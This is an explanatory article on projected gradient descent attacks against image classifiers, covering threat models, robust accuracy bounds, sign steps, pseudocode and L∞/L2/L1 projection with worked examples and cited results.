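# Projected gradient attacks: how step size, step count and clipping affect measured adversarial robustness

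## What robust accuracy is and what an attack can show about it

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The model usually classifies images, and the changes are so small that a person would hardly notice them. PGD takes many small steps, each in a direction that raises the model's error, and after each step it brings the altered image back within a fixed distance of the original. Researchers run PGD on a set of test images and report the share that the model still classifies correctly. Papers often call this share the model's robust accuracy, though it is actually an upper bound on robust accuracy. The gap between the two depends on how well the researchers set up the attack.

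Attacks that exploit this weakness are older than projected gradient descent. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them back to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Work on deep networks started with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that hardly perceptible changes to images could make accurate classifiers fail and called the altered images "adversarial examples".

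### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a class. A colour image has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), usually rescaled from the stored range of 0 to 255 to a range of 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, so it becomes a list of 3,072 numbers. The network uses this list to compute one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the common practice of treating these numbers as the probabilities of the classes. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

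The loss measures how badly a prediction misses the correct label. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. With ten classes, any loss above 2.30 guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one.

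Below that threshold, the loss doesn't reliably indicate whether the answer is right. If the correct class has probability 0.4 and a wrong class has 0.5, the model is wrong, with a loss of 0.92. If the correct class has probability 0.3 and the other nine classes share the rest equally, the model is right, even though its loss is higher, at 1.20. An attack that raises the loss therefore optimizes a proxy for the actual goal, which is a wrong answer.

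The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope is how fast the loss changes as that number changes slightly. An attack uses this gradient to adjust the image and raise the loss, while keeping the model's parameters fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, which it adjusts to lower the loss.

Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, use a linear model to explain why tiny adjustments can be enough to change a model's output. The model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every xᵢ may move by at most ε, the attacker does the most damage by moving each one by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then shifts by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). With 3,072 weights of average size 0.01 and an ε of 0.03, each input number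 shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but together they shift it by 0.92. Deep networks are not linear, so their gradient accurately predicts changes in the score only close to the point where the attacker computed it.

### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within an allowed budget, so that the model gets it wrong. Without a budget, anyone could defeat a classifier by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and keeping the label "cat". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore insist that every claim of robustness come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that a claim without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

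In most evaluations, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class. The standard assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, which *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes as knowledge of the architecture, parameters, defence, loss function and gradients. Few real attackers know this much. The main reason for assuming it, given by NIST, is to test a system against the worst case. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an uninformed one, but the reverse does not hold.

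A norm and a perturbation budget ε define the attacker's capability. The norm measures the size of a change δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), and ε is the largest size allowed. Three norms are common, and a change that is small under one can be large under another. The table shows the size of two changes to a CIFAR-10 image under each norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Size of the change δ | All 3,072 numbers move by 8/255 | One number moves by 0.5 |
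|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest \|δᵢ\| | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| L2 | √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| L1 | \|δ₁\| + … + \|δₙ\| | 96.4 | 0.5 |

A robustness figure means very little without its norm, because a change that fits the budget in one norm can far exceed the budget in another. *RobustBench*, a benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues for comparing models, uses budgets of 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm for CIFAR-10. Changing every colour value in an image by 8/255 fits the L∞ budget but is more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a single colour value by 0.5 fits the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L∞ budget.

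A budget of 8/255 lets an attack change every colour value of every pixel at once by up to 8 in stored pixel values, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Papers don't all use the same scale for the budget. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) uses the 0-to-255 scale and gives its CIFAR-10 budget as 16, which is 16/255 on the 0-to-1 scale and twice what the benchmark allows.

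These budgets don't cover everything real attackers can do, such as rotating an image or putting a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough to study and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. The budgets are also meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same, so that a changed answer is a mistake.

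### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly when nobody has touched them. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and with c(x) for the model's answer to x,

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ min over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[c(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. One bad δ anywhere in the budget turns that image's contribution from 1 to 0. The measure is thus a worst case over changes but an average over images, and, as Jung and Szyller point out, a high average reveals nothing about the images that are easiest to attack.

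Leaving the image unchanged (δ = 0) is one of the allowed changes, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "adversarial example" only when the model classified the original image correctly, while some other papers do not require this. Robust accuracy is the same under both definitions, because an image that the model misclassifies without any change already counts as a failure.

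Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because it depends on every image the attacker is allowed to produce. Even if the attacker may use only whole-number pixel values, a budget of 8/255 lets each of the image's 3,072 numbers take up to 17 values. That makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidate images around a single original, too many to test individually. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method stays practical as the problem grows.

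### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Evaluators cannot check every allowed change to an image, so they search for one that makes the model misclassify it. An attack with 40 steps tries about 40 changes per image. It can miss a change that would cause an error, so the model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

If an attack succeeds, the altered image proves that an adversarial example exists within the budget, and anyone can check it by running the model on that image. A failed attack alone doesn't show whether there is no such example or the search missed one.

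Szegedy and colleagues found an example of this in their first experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They added random noise to the training images of a small network with two hidden layers. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on the 0-to-1 scale) caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images, so someone who had tested only with noise would have called the network very robust. Changes computed by optimisation, with an average size of 0.065, caused errors on every image.

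PGD is a far better search than random noise, but it can also miss adversarial examples that exist. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 clean test images. Attack A finds adversarial examples for 30 of those 90, and attack B finds them for 45. Running only A would give a robust accuracy of 60%, while running only B would give 45%. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the model's true robust accuracy, but B's is more informative because it is tighter. The true value could be 45%, 20% or zero.

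Some papers instead report the attack success rate, usually as a share of the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. This rate is 30 out of 90, or 33%, for A and 45 out of 90, or 50%, for B. The weaker attack can still lower the bound on robust accuracy. If A fooled 5 images that B did not, the two attacks together fooled 50 images, and the bound drops to 40%.

Differences of this kind can change which model looks best. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a model with an add-on called MeanSparse keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. That would put it ahead of a rival at 73.71%. Another attack, which substitutes an approximate gradient where the model's own is of little use, lowered the MeanSparse model's accuracy to 73.10%, and it now ranks second.

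### Bounds from below

A certificate is a proof, for one model and one image, that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a model may be robust on an image even if nobody has proved it. Some certificates are statistical. For example, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a lower bound on accuracy that holds with a chosen high probability.

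If a certificate covered 25 of the 100 images above, the robust accuracy would lie between 25% and the 45% left by attack B, with the 20 images in between undecided. A single adversarial example inside the certified budget refutes a certificate, as Jung and Szyller observe, so attacks are a useful check on proofs. One more adversarial example barely weakens a claim of "45% under attack B", which already allows for many failures. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both figures for its own models, and the accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than the certified accuracy at every budget, as it must be if the certificates are sound. Even a sound certificate covers only the images that have been certified, not new ones.

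### Settings of the attack, not of the model

Most published robustness figures come without a certificate, so they are only as reliable as the attack that produced them. The quality of a PGD attack depends heavily on its step size, its number of steps, and the clipping that returns the image to its perturbation budget. Changing these settings changes which points the search visits, which can change the reported figure even though the model and its true robust accuracy stay the same. If clipping lets the image leave the budget, the attack will count successes that the threat model forbids, and the reported figure may no longer be an upper bound on the robust accuracy the evaluator meant to measure.

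Mosbach and colleagues tested how much an attack's settings change measured accuracy. They trained a digit classifier with clean logit pairing, which others had proposed as a defence needing little computation, and attacked it on 1,000 test images with a budget of 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. PGD at its customary settings, 40 steps of size 2.55, left an accuracy of 62.4%. Using 200 steps of size 50 lowered it to 29.1%, and repeating that attack from 10,000 random starting points lowered it to 4.1%. Under the same three attacks, a second network trained entirely on adversarial examples had accuracies of 95.2%, 92.7% and 88.0%. The customary settings had overstated the first model's robustness by at least 58 percentage points and the second's by at least 7, so no fixed correction could have converted the weak attack's results into the strong attack's.

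## How the attack is built, one iteration at a time

For each test image, PGD searches for an approximate solution to a constrained maximisation problem. If x is the image, y its correct label, δ the change and L the loss, the problem is to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The adversarial image must stay within the perturbation budget, and every pixel value must stay in the valid range, because an image file cannot store a value below black or above full brightness. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states both conditions, while some descriptions of the attack mention only the budget.

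PGD searches for the maximum loss within the budget in steps, because no formula gives this maximum for a deep network, whose loss can have many separate peaks there. At each step, PGD approximates the loss near the current image with a linear function, which is easy to maximise exactly, and moves the image a short distance in the direction that increases this function most. It then repeats the process from the new image.

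### Why the step uses the gradient's sign

Let x′ be the current altered image and g = (g₁, …, gₙ) the gradient of the loss at x′. For a small further change v,

L(x′ + v, y) ≈ L(x′, y) + g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ.

The best step is the vector v that maximizes g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ, where the size of v is at most the step size α. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, note that attackers usually measure the step in the same norm as the budget, so the best step depends on the norm.

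In the L∞ norm, each vᵢ can take any value from −α to α, whatever the others do. As in the linear model described earlier, the best choice is to move every coordinate the full distance, here α, in its uphill direction. The whole step is therefore

v = α · sign(g),

where the sign function turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by α(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

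In the L2 norm, the coordinates share a single allowance, so a large move in one leaves less for the rest. The sum equals the length of g times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when v points straight along the gradient, which gives

v = α · g / ‖g‖₂

and a predicted rise of α‖g‖₂. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give both formulas, and add that in the L1 norm the best step puts the whole move into the one coordinate with the steepest slope. Changing one number at a time is slow, so practical L1 attacks spread each step over more coordinates.

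Suppose the gradient is (0.6, 0.02, −0.3) and α is 1. Under the L∞ limit, the sign step (1, 1, −1) raises the linear approximation by 0.92. Scaling the gradient until its largest entry is 1 gives (1, 0.03, −0.5), which raises the approximation by only 0.75 because the second and third coordinates move less than the limit allows. Under the L2 limit, the normalised gradient does better, raising the approximation by 0.67. A sign step of length 1, which is (0.58, 0.58, −0.58), raises it by 0.53 because a third of its squared length is in the second coordinate, where the gradient is small.

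### What the sign discards

The sign step moves a coordinate with a slope of 0.02 as far as one with a slope of 0.6. If the loss were exactly linear, this would be no disadvantage under the L∞ norm. On a curved loss, a slope close to zero may change sign a short distance away, and the full-sized step then moves that coordinate in the wrong direction.

The textbook method, projected gradient ascent, keeps the gradient's magnitudes and adds αg at each step. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, observes that practitioners prefer repeated sign steps, and that "projected gradient descent" is the wrong name for an attack that increases the loss. The name makes sense only if the attack descends on the negative of the loss, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

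One reason to prefer the sign step is that raw gradients vary widely in size. When a model is almost certain of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is close to zero and usually so are its slopes. Maini and colleagues say that the gradients at the original images are typically too small for efficient progress. The sign step has the same length whatever the size of the gradient, so an evaluator can choose α in pixel units. Using signs also makes the attack independent of some programming details. For example, averaging the loss over a batch of 200 images instead of 100 halves every image's gradient, which would halve a raw step but leaves the signs unchanged. *Adversarial flows* (2024) accordingly treats signed steps as a form of normalised gradient descent, with the L∞ norm in place of the Euclidean one.

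In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much the gradient's magnitudes affect the attack. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model that had some resistance to such attacks, using seven steps and a budget of 8/255, and tuned the step size separately for each version of the attack. They searched between 0.2ε and 2ε for sign steps, but had to search from 1 to beyond 30,000 for raw gradients.

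| Version of the attack | Accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixel values at the edge of the budget after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient steps | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient steps, running total not clipped | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Raw steps did better than sign steps at first but worse by the end. The early lead is hard to interpret because the sign version started from a random point and the others from the original image. The final order was fairly consistent elsewhere, with sign steps leaving a lower accuracy than raw steps in 15 of 19 combinations of model and budget on three datasets.

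The last row of the table suggests that clipping caused much of the raw version's trouble. For that row, Yang and colleagues let the running total of raw steps grow past the budget and clipped only the copy they gave to the model, so the total kept the magnitudes that clipping would have erased. This variant matched or beat sign steps in all 19 combinations, but never by more than 1.2 percentage points, and in a further test its advantage shrank as the number of steps rose to 20. Discarding magnitudes therefore seems to weaken a long attack only slightly.

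Their theoretical explanation is weaker than these measurements. They proved that, for a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, the gain from a step has an upper bound that grows with the distance moved. Larger moves could therefore gain more, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

### One large step or several small ones

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single sign step from the original image, with α = ε:

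x + ε · sign(g).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the fast gradient sign method from a linear approximation of the loss. The method needs only one gradient. A step of size ε from the original image cannot exceed the L∞ budget, so the result only needs clipping to the valid pixel range.

For some models, this one step does the most damage possible within the L∞ budget. Logistic regression, for example, computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability. The loss always rises as the sum moves towards the wrong class, so the slope for each input has the same sign everywhere, and the signs of the first gradient give the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with a budget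 of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

In a deep network, changing one pixel can change the slope of the loss with respect to another. Suppose that changing two pixel values by a and b changes the loss by a + 0.1b − 0.1ab, and that the budget lets each value change by up to 8 in either direction. At the start both slopes are positive (1 and 0.1), so FGSM moves straight to (8, 8), which raises the loss by 2.4. An attack with steps of 2 also starts by raising both values, to (2, 2), but the new gradient there has a slope of −0.1 for b. The attack therefore starts lowering b, and moves through (4, 0), (6, −2), (8, −4) and (8, −6) to reach (8, −8) after six steps. This raises the loss by 13.6, the most that any change within the budget can achieve.

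The loss of real networks also curves in this way. Mądry and colleagues found that the changes PGD finds align less and less with the gradient at the original image as the budget grows. Some had a negative inner product with that gradient, so a linear approximation at the original image would have predicted a fall in the loss.

The effect on accuracy can be large. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested attacks on an image classifier using all 50,000 validation images from the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. FGSM, which takes a single step, halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget, but raising the budget hardly lowered it further until ε reached 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. Repeated steps of size 1 fooled the classifier more often than FGSM at every budget below 48. Kurakin et al. suggest that the single step adds noise in proportion to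 ε, which eventually ruins the image, while the repeated steps make finer changes.

On a model with a flatter loss, the extra steps may raise the error rate very little. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter, trains a digit classifier on PGD examples with a budget of 0.1. The classifier's error rate was 2.58% under FGSM, 2.83% under 20 steps of PGD and 2.86% under 40. Plots in the chapter show that its loss varies far less around an image than a normally trained network's. An evaluator cannot assume such flatness in advance, so a good result against FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness.

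### The full procedure

The following pseudocode describes an untargeted L∞ attack on one image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The function clip(z, a, b) moves each coordinate of z to the nearest value between a and b.

```
Inputs: model, loss L, image x, label y,
        budget ε, step size α, step count T

 1  δ ← 0, or a random value from −ε to ε for each coordinate
 2  x′ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1)
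 3  if the model misclassifies x′: return x′ as a success
 4  best ← x′
 5  repeat T times:
 6      g ← gradient of L(x′, y) with respect to x′
 7      x′ ← x′ + α · sign(g)
 8      x′ ← clip(x′, x − ε, x + ε)
 9      x′ ← clip(x′, 0, 1)
10      if the model misclassifies x′: return x′ as a success
11      if L(x′, y) > L(best, y): best ← x′
12  return best as a failure
```

Lines 1 to 4 choose a starting point and check whether the model misclassifies it, since a random start can already be an adversarial example. Images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation need no attack.

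Line 6 computes the gradient at the current point x′. Mądry and colleagues write the gradient at the original image x in their update formula, evidently as shorthand. Taken literally, the formula would give every step the same signs, and an attack starting from x could never move beyond the FGSM point.

Line 7 adds the step to the current image, so the changes accumulate. The pseudocode by Gupta and colleagues omits this addition, although their text includes it. An attack that copied their line exactly would never change the image by more than α, however many steps it took.

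Line 8 enforces the budget by projection, which moves the input to the nearest allowed point in Euclidean distance. In the L∞ norm, each coordinate has its own allowed interval, so projection clips each coordinate separately. In other norms, the budget constrains the coordinates jointly, and projection takes more work.

Line 9 enforces the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues combine it with line 8 in a single formula on the 0-to-255 scale, where X is an original pixel value and X′ the value after the step:

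min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}.

The order of the two clips makes no difference here, because the original value lies in both intervals, but leaving one out can change the result. The code in *From adversarial examples to training robust models* clips only to the budget, so it can push black pixels below zero, and the error rates quoted above may include some images with invalid pixel values.

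Line 10 tests for success after every step. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard versions of PGD in three software libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) skip this test and always run all T steps. That wastes computation, since a successful attack often needs fewer than 10 steps. It can also distort the result, because an evaluator who tests only the last image misses any adversarial example the attack produced at an earlier step.

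Line 11 keeps the iterate with the highest loss, because a step of fixed size can overshoot a peak and leave the last image with a lower loss than an earlier one. Croce and Hein's attack does the same. The test in line 10 is still needed because, as explained earlier, a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. An attack that kept only the image with the highest loss could therefore discard a misclassified image and return one that the model classifies correctly.

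These checks add almost no computation, because the success test, the loss comparison and the next gradient all use the model's scores at the new x′. A full run therefore needs T gradient computations and T + 1 evaluations of the model.

### Three pixels, three steps

As an example, three pixels have values 100, 250 and 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, the budget ε is 8, the step size α is 3, and the gradient signs stay at (+, +, −) throughout. The budget allows the first pixel to range from 92 to 108. It would allow 242 to 258 for the second and −5 to 11 for the third, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so their ranges are 242 to 255 and 0 to 11.

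| Step | After adding α · sign(g) | After clipping to the budget | After clipping to 0–255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (103, 253, 0) | (103, 253, 0) | (103, 253, 0) |
| 2 | (106, 256, −3) | (106, 256, −3) | (106, 255, 0) |
| 3 | (109, 258, −3) | (108, 258, −3) | (108, 255, 0) |

The pixels have changed by +8, +5 and −3, so only the first could use its whole budget. The second could have moved down by 8 and the third up by 8, but the gradient points the other way in both cases. If the three slopes were equal in size, the attack would raise the loss by 16/24, or two thirds, of what the budget alone would allow. An attacker therefore has less room to change very bright and very dark areas of an image than the stated ε suggests.

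A fourth step with the same signs would leave the image at (108, 255, 0). FGSM would have reached the same point with one step of 8, because extra steps help only when a sign changes along the way. For example, if the first pixel's slope turned negative at 108, the next step would bring it back to 105.

### Clean or random start

Kurakin and colleagues start from the original image, which makes the attack repeatable, while Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget. Durgule (2026) also uses a random start to evaluate clothing-image classifiers in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. The attack draws each coordinate's change uniformly between −ε and ε, then moves any pixel value outside the valid range back into it.

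A random start helps when the loss is unusually flat at the original image but steep nearby. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* warns that training can produce this pattern if the attack used in training always begins at the same points. The first gradient from a clean start would then be misleading, but a random start would probably land where the slopes are more typical. Random starts also let the evaluator repeat the attack and count it as successful if any run succeeds. However, a coordinate may start near the wrong edge of its interval and have to move almost 2ε to reach the other, compared with ε from a clean start.

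Whether the attack starts from a random point or the clean image often matters little. In a seven-step test with sign steps, Yang and colleagues measured 43.20% accuracy from a random start and 43.27% from a clean one. The test used a single model with apparently useful gradients, so the difference could be larger on a model whose loss is flat around the original images.

### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack lowers the loss for its chosen wrong class, y*, instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Line 7 becomes

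x′ ← x′ − α · sign(gradient of L(x′, y*) with respect to x′),

and the attack succeeds when the model answers y*. Line 11 must then keep the image with the lowest loss. Unlike in the untargeted case, a low enough loss guarantees success: below 0.69, the target class has a probability above one half.

Kurakin and colleagues used this method because many untargeted errors on ImageNet, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog, are uninteresting. For each image, they targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and the attack made the model misclassify most images even with small perturbations.

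Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so an evaluator can run a targeted attack towards each wrong class. On CIFAR-10 this takes up to nine runs per image, but it can find errors that an untargeted attack misses. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, which may push the image towards a class it can't reach within the budget, even though it could reach another wrong class. AutoAttack includes a targeted version of PGD that, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, tries a different class when one fails.

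Two implementations of the attack can give different results with the same settings. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, runs three implementations on five CIFAR-10 images from a clean start. With a budget of 0.1 and five steps of 0.02, the untargeted attack left accuracy at 20% in Foolbox and 0% in the other two. With a budget of 0.2 and ten steps of 0.02, the attack targeting "dog" succeeded on 20% of the images in Foolbox and 100% in the other two. Five images are too few to rank the libraries, and the tutorial does not explain the gap. Still, a difference of four images out of five is a good reason to check an implementation against a second one before trusting the accuracy it reports.

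## Clipping the perturbation to its budget

After each step, PGD projects the image onto the allowed set, moving it to the nearest allowed point in Euclidean distance even when another norm defines the budget. For the L∞, L2 and L1 budgets, exactly one point is always nearest, because if two points tied, the point halfway between them would also be allowed and would be nearer.

The examples below give only the change δ, not the whole image.

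### Rescaling for L2

If a change is longer than an L2 budget allows, the nearest allowed point lies on the straight line back to the original image, so the projection shrinks the change without turning it:

δ ← δ · ε / ‖δ‖₂, if ‖δ‖₂ > ε.

The perturbation (6, 8) has an L2 length of 10, so projection onto an L2 budget of 5 halves it to (3, 4). Under an L∞ budget of 5, projection clips each coordinate separately and gives (5, 5), which points in a different direction from (6, 8).

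### A common threshold for L1

Rescaling would also satisfy an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, but it wouldn't give the nearest point. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, show that the projection subtracts the same amount θ from the size of every coordinate, sets any coordinate smaller than θ to zero, and keeps the signs:

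δᵢ ← sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − θ, 0).

The projection shrinks every coordinate that stays nonzero by the same amount because the distance depends on the squares of the reductions. Shrinking two coordinates by 2 each removes the same total as shrinking one by 3 and the other by 1, but moves the perturbation a smaller distance.

To find θ, the algorithm sorts the coordinates from largest to smallest size. For each j, it adds up the j largest sizes, subtracts ε and divides by j. It sets θ to the result for the largest j at which the j-th size exceeds that result. For the change (5, 3, 1) and ε = 4, the candidates for θ are 1, 2 and 1.67. The third size, 1, is below 1.67, but the second size, 3, is above 2, so θ is 2 and the projection is (3, 1, 0). The projection is 3 away from (5, 3, 1), while rescaling gives (2.22, 1.33, 0.44), which is 3.29 away.

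Sorting n coordinates takes time proportional to n log n, and Duchi and colleagues also give a version whose expected time is proportional to n. Either takes much less time than computing the gradient of a large network.

### The valid input range

The pixel values must also stay in the valid range. An L∞ attack can clip to the budget and the range in either order and still reach the nearest allowed point. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proves this and shows that it fails for L2.

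Suppose the first value in each example above is 254 on the 0-to-255 scale, so it can rise by only 1, and the other values are well inside the range. The table compares the two orders of clipping with the exact projection.

| Method | L2: from (6, 8), ε = 5 | Budget used | L1: from (5, 3, 1), ε = 4 | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget first, then range | (1, 4) | 4.12 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Range first, then budget | (0.62, 4.96) | 5 | (0.67, 2.67, 0.67) | 4 |
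| Exact projection | (1, 4.90) | 5 | (1, 2.5, 0.5) | 4 |

Every result in the table satisfies both the budget and the range. Clipping to the range only makes changes smaller, so it cannot push a perturbation over the budget. Shrinking a perturbation to fit the budget moves each value back towards the original, so it cannot push a value out of range. One round of the two clips therefore satisfies both constraints, and repeating them changes nothing.

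Clipping to the budget first assigns some of it to a pixel that has no room to change, and the second clip discards that share, which is half the budget in the L1 example. Clipping to the range first avoids the waste in this example but shrinks the nearly white pixel's change unnecessarily. Liang and colleagues found that clipping to the range first comes much closer to the exact L2 projection in practice, and AutoAttack uses this order.

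An exact method has to handle both constraints together. For L2, it shrinks the change by some factor, clips to the range, and adjusts the factor until the clipped change has length exactly ε. In the example, the factor is 0.61. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) derives these combined projections for L1, L2 and a budget on the number of changed values.

The valid pixel range also matters to attacks that project onto something other than a budget. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which is part of AutoAttack, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. It approximates the boundary between two classes with a flat surface and moves to the nearest point on that surface within the range. If the surface lies entirely outside the range, the attack moves to the corner of the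 range closest to the surface.

### "Mind the box"

The valid range matters most for L1 because L1 budgets are large. Croce and Hein use ε = 12 for CIFAR-10. The budget alone would let a single colour value change by 12, but the valid range limits each change to at most 1. Much of what the L1 budget allows is therefore outside the valid range, and an attacker must change at least 12 colour values to use the whole budget.

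Earlier L1 versions of PGD clipped to the budget first and then to the pixel range. Croce and Hein proved that this never uses more of the budget than the exact projection, and uses strictly less under mild conditions. A later step may use some of the unused budget, but the loss recurs whenever a step pushes pixels out of range. Croce and Hein also simulated single steps from random images. When a step changed fewer than 50 values, clipping in two stages used far less than the full budget, while the exact projection used all of it. SLIDE, one of the earlier attacks, changes about 31 values per step on CIFAR-10.

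Their exact projection keeps the common threshold and adds a cap. If u is the change before projection and γᵢ is the room that value i has left in the direction of its change, the new size of the change is

max(0, min(|uᵢ| − λ, γᵢ)),

with λ chosen so that the sizes add up to ε, or λ = 0 if they already fit. In the L1 example above, λ is 0.5. Finding λ takes a sort, so the exact projection costs about as much as the ordinary L1 one.

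The pixel range also changes the best L1 step. Without it, the whole step would go into the coordinate with the steepest slope. But that coordinate soon reaches black or full brightness, so the rest of the budget goes to the next steepest, and so on. A random pixel value can move 0.5 on average before reaching its limit, so it takes about 24 values to use up a budget of 12 (the exact expectation is 24.7).

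Croce and Hein built these results into an attack called L1-APGD, which adjusts its own step size and the number of values it changes. It starts with a larger budget, 3ε for the first 30% of its iterations and 2ε for the next 30%, and projects onto the smaller budget each time the budget shrinks. They use the larger budgets because they expect the points with the highest loss to lie on edges and corners of the allowed set, which an attack reaches slowly when it must stay inside.

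They tested the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 12. The table shows the accuracy of five of their twelve models. SLIDE and L1-APGD ran for 100 iterations each, and L1-AutoAttack is a larger ensemble that includes repeated runs of L1-APGD.

| Model | Clean | SLIDE | L1-APGD | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L1 changes with L1-APGD | 87.1% | 66.6% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| Trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes | 82.1% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 46.5% |
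| Trained against L2 changes | 91.5% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 26.9% |
| Trained against L∞ changes | 88.7% | 14.2% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| Defended by a method that masks gradients | 79.4% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% |

L1-APGD lowered accuracy more than SLIDE did on eleven of the twelve models. The exception is the model in the last row, whose gradients gave both attacks poor search directions. A search without gradients lowered its accuracy to 20.2%. The largest gap was on another model trained against L2 changes, whose accuracy was 48.8% under SLIDE and 37.1% under L1-APGD.

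These figures compare whole attacks. To isolate the effect of the projection, Croce and Hein ran each attack with both projections on two models. The exact projection helped in almost every case, greatly for L1-APGD and slightly for the older attacks. Correcting only the projection in an old L1 attack should therefore improve it modestly.

The choice of attack mattered even more in training. A model trained with ten steps of SLIDE still resisted SLIDE, but its accuracy fell to almost zero under 100 steps of L1-APGD. Croce and Hein suspect that the model had learned to resist only perturbations that alter the same fixed number of pixels as SLIDE's, but they have not established this.

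### How clipping alters the search

Projection undoes part of the preceding step. Under an L∞ budget it does this separately for each coordinate, and a pixel at the edge of the budget stays there until its slope changes sign. In the seven-step test by Yang and colleagues described earlier, most pixel values ended up at the edge. The edge is the best allowed value for a pixel whose slope still points outwards, so this isn't a fault in itself. But it means that later steps change few pixels, and some of those may only jump back and forth.

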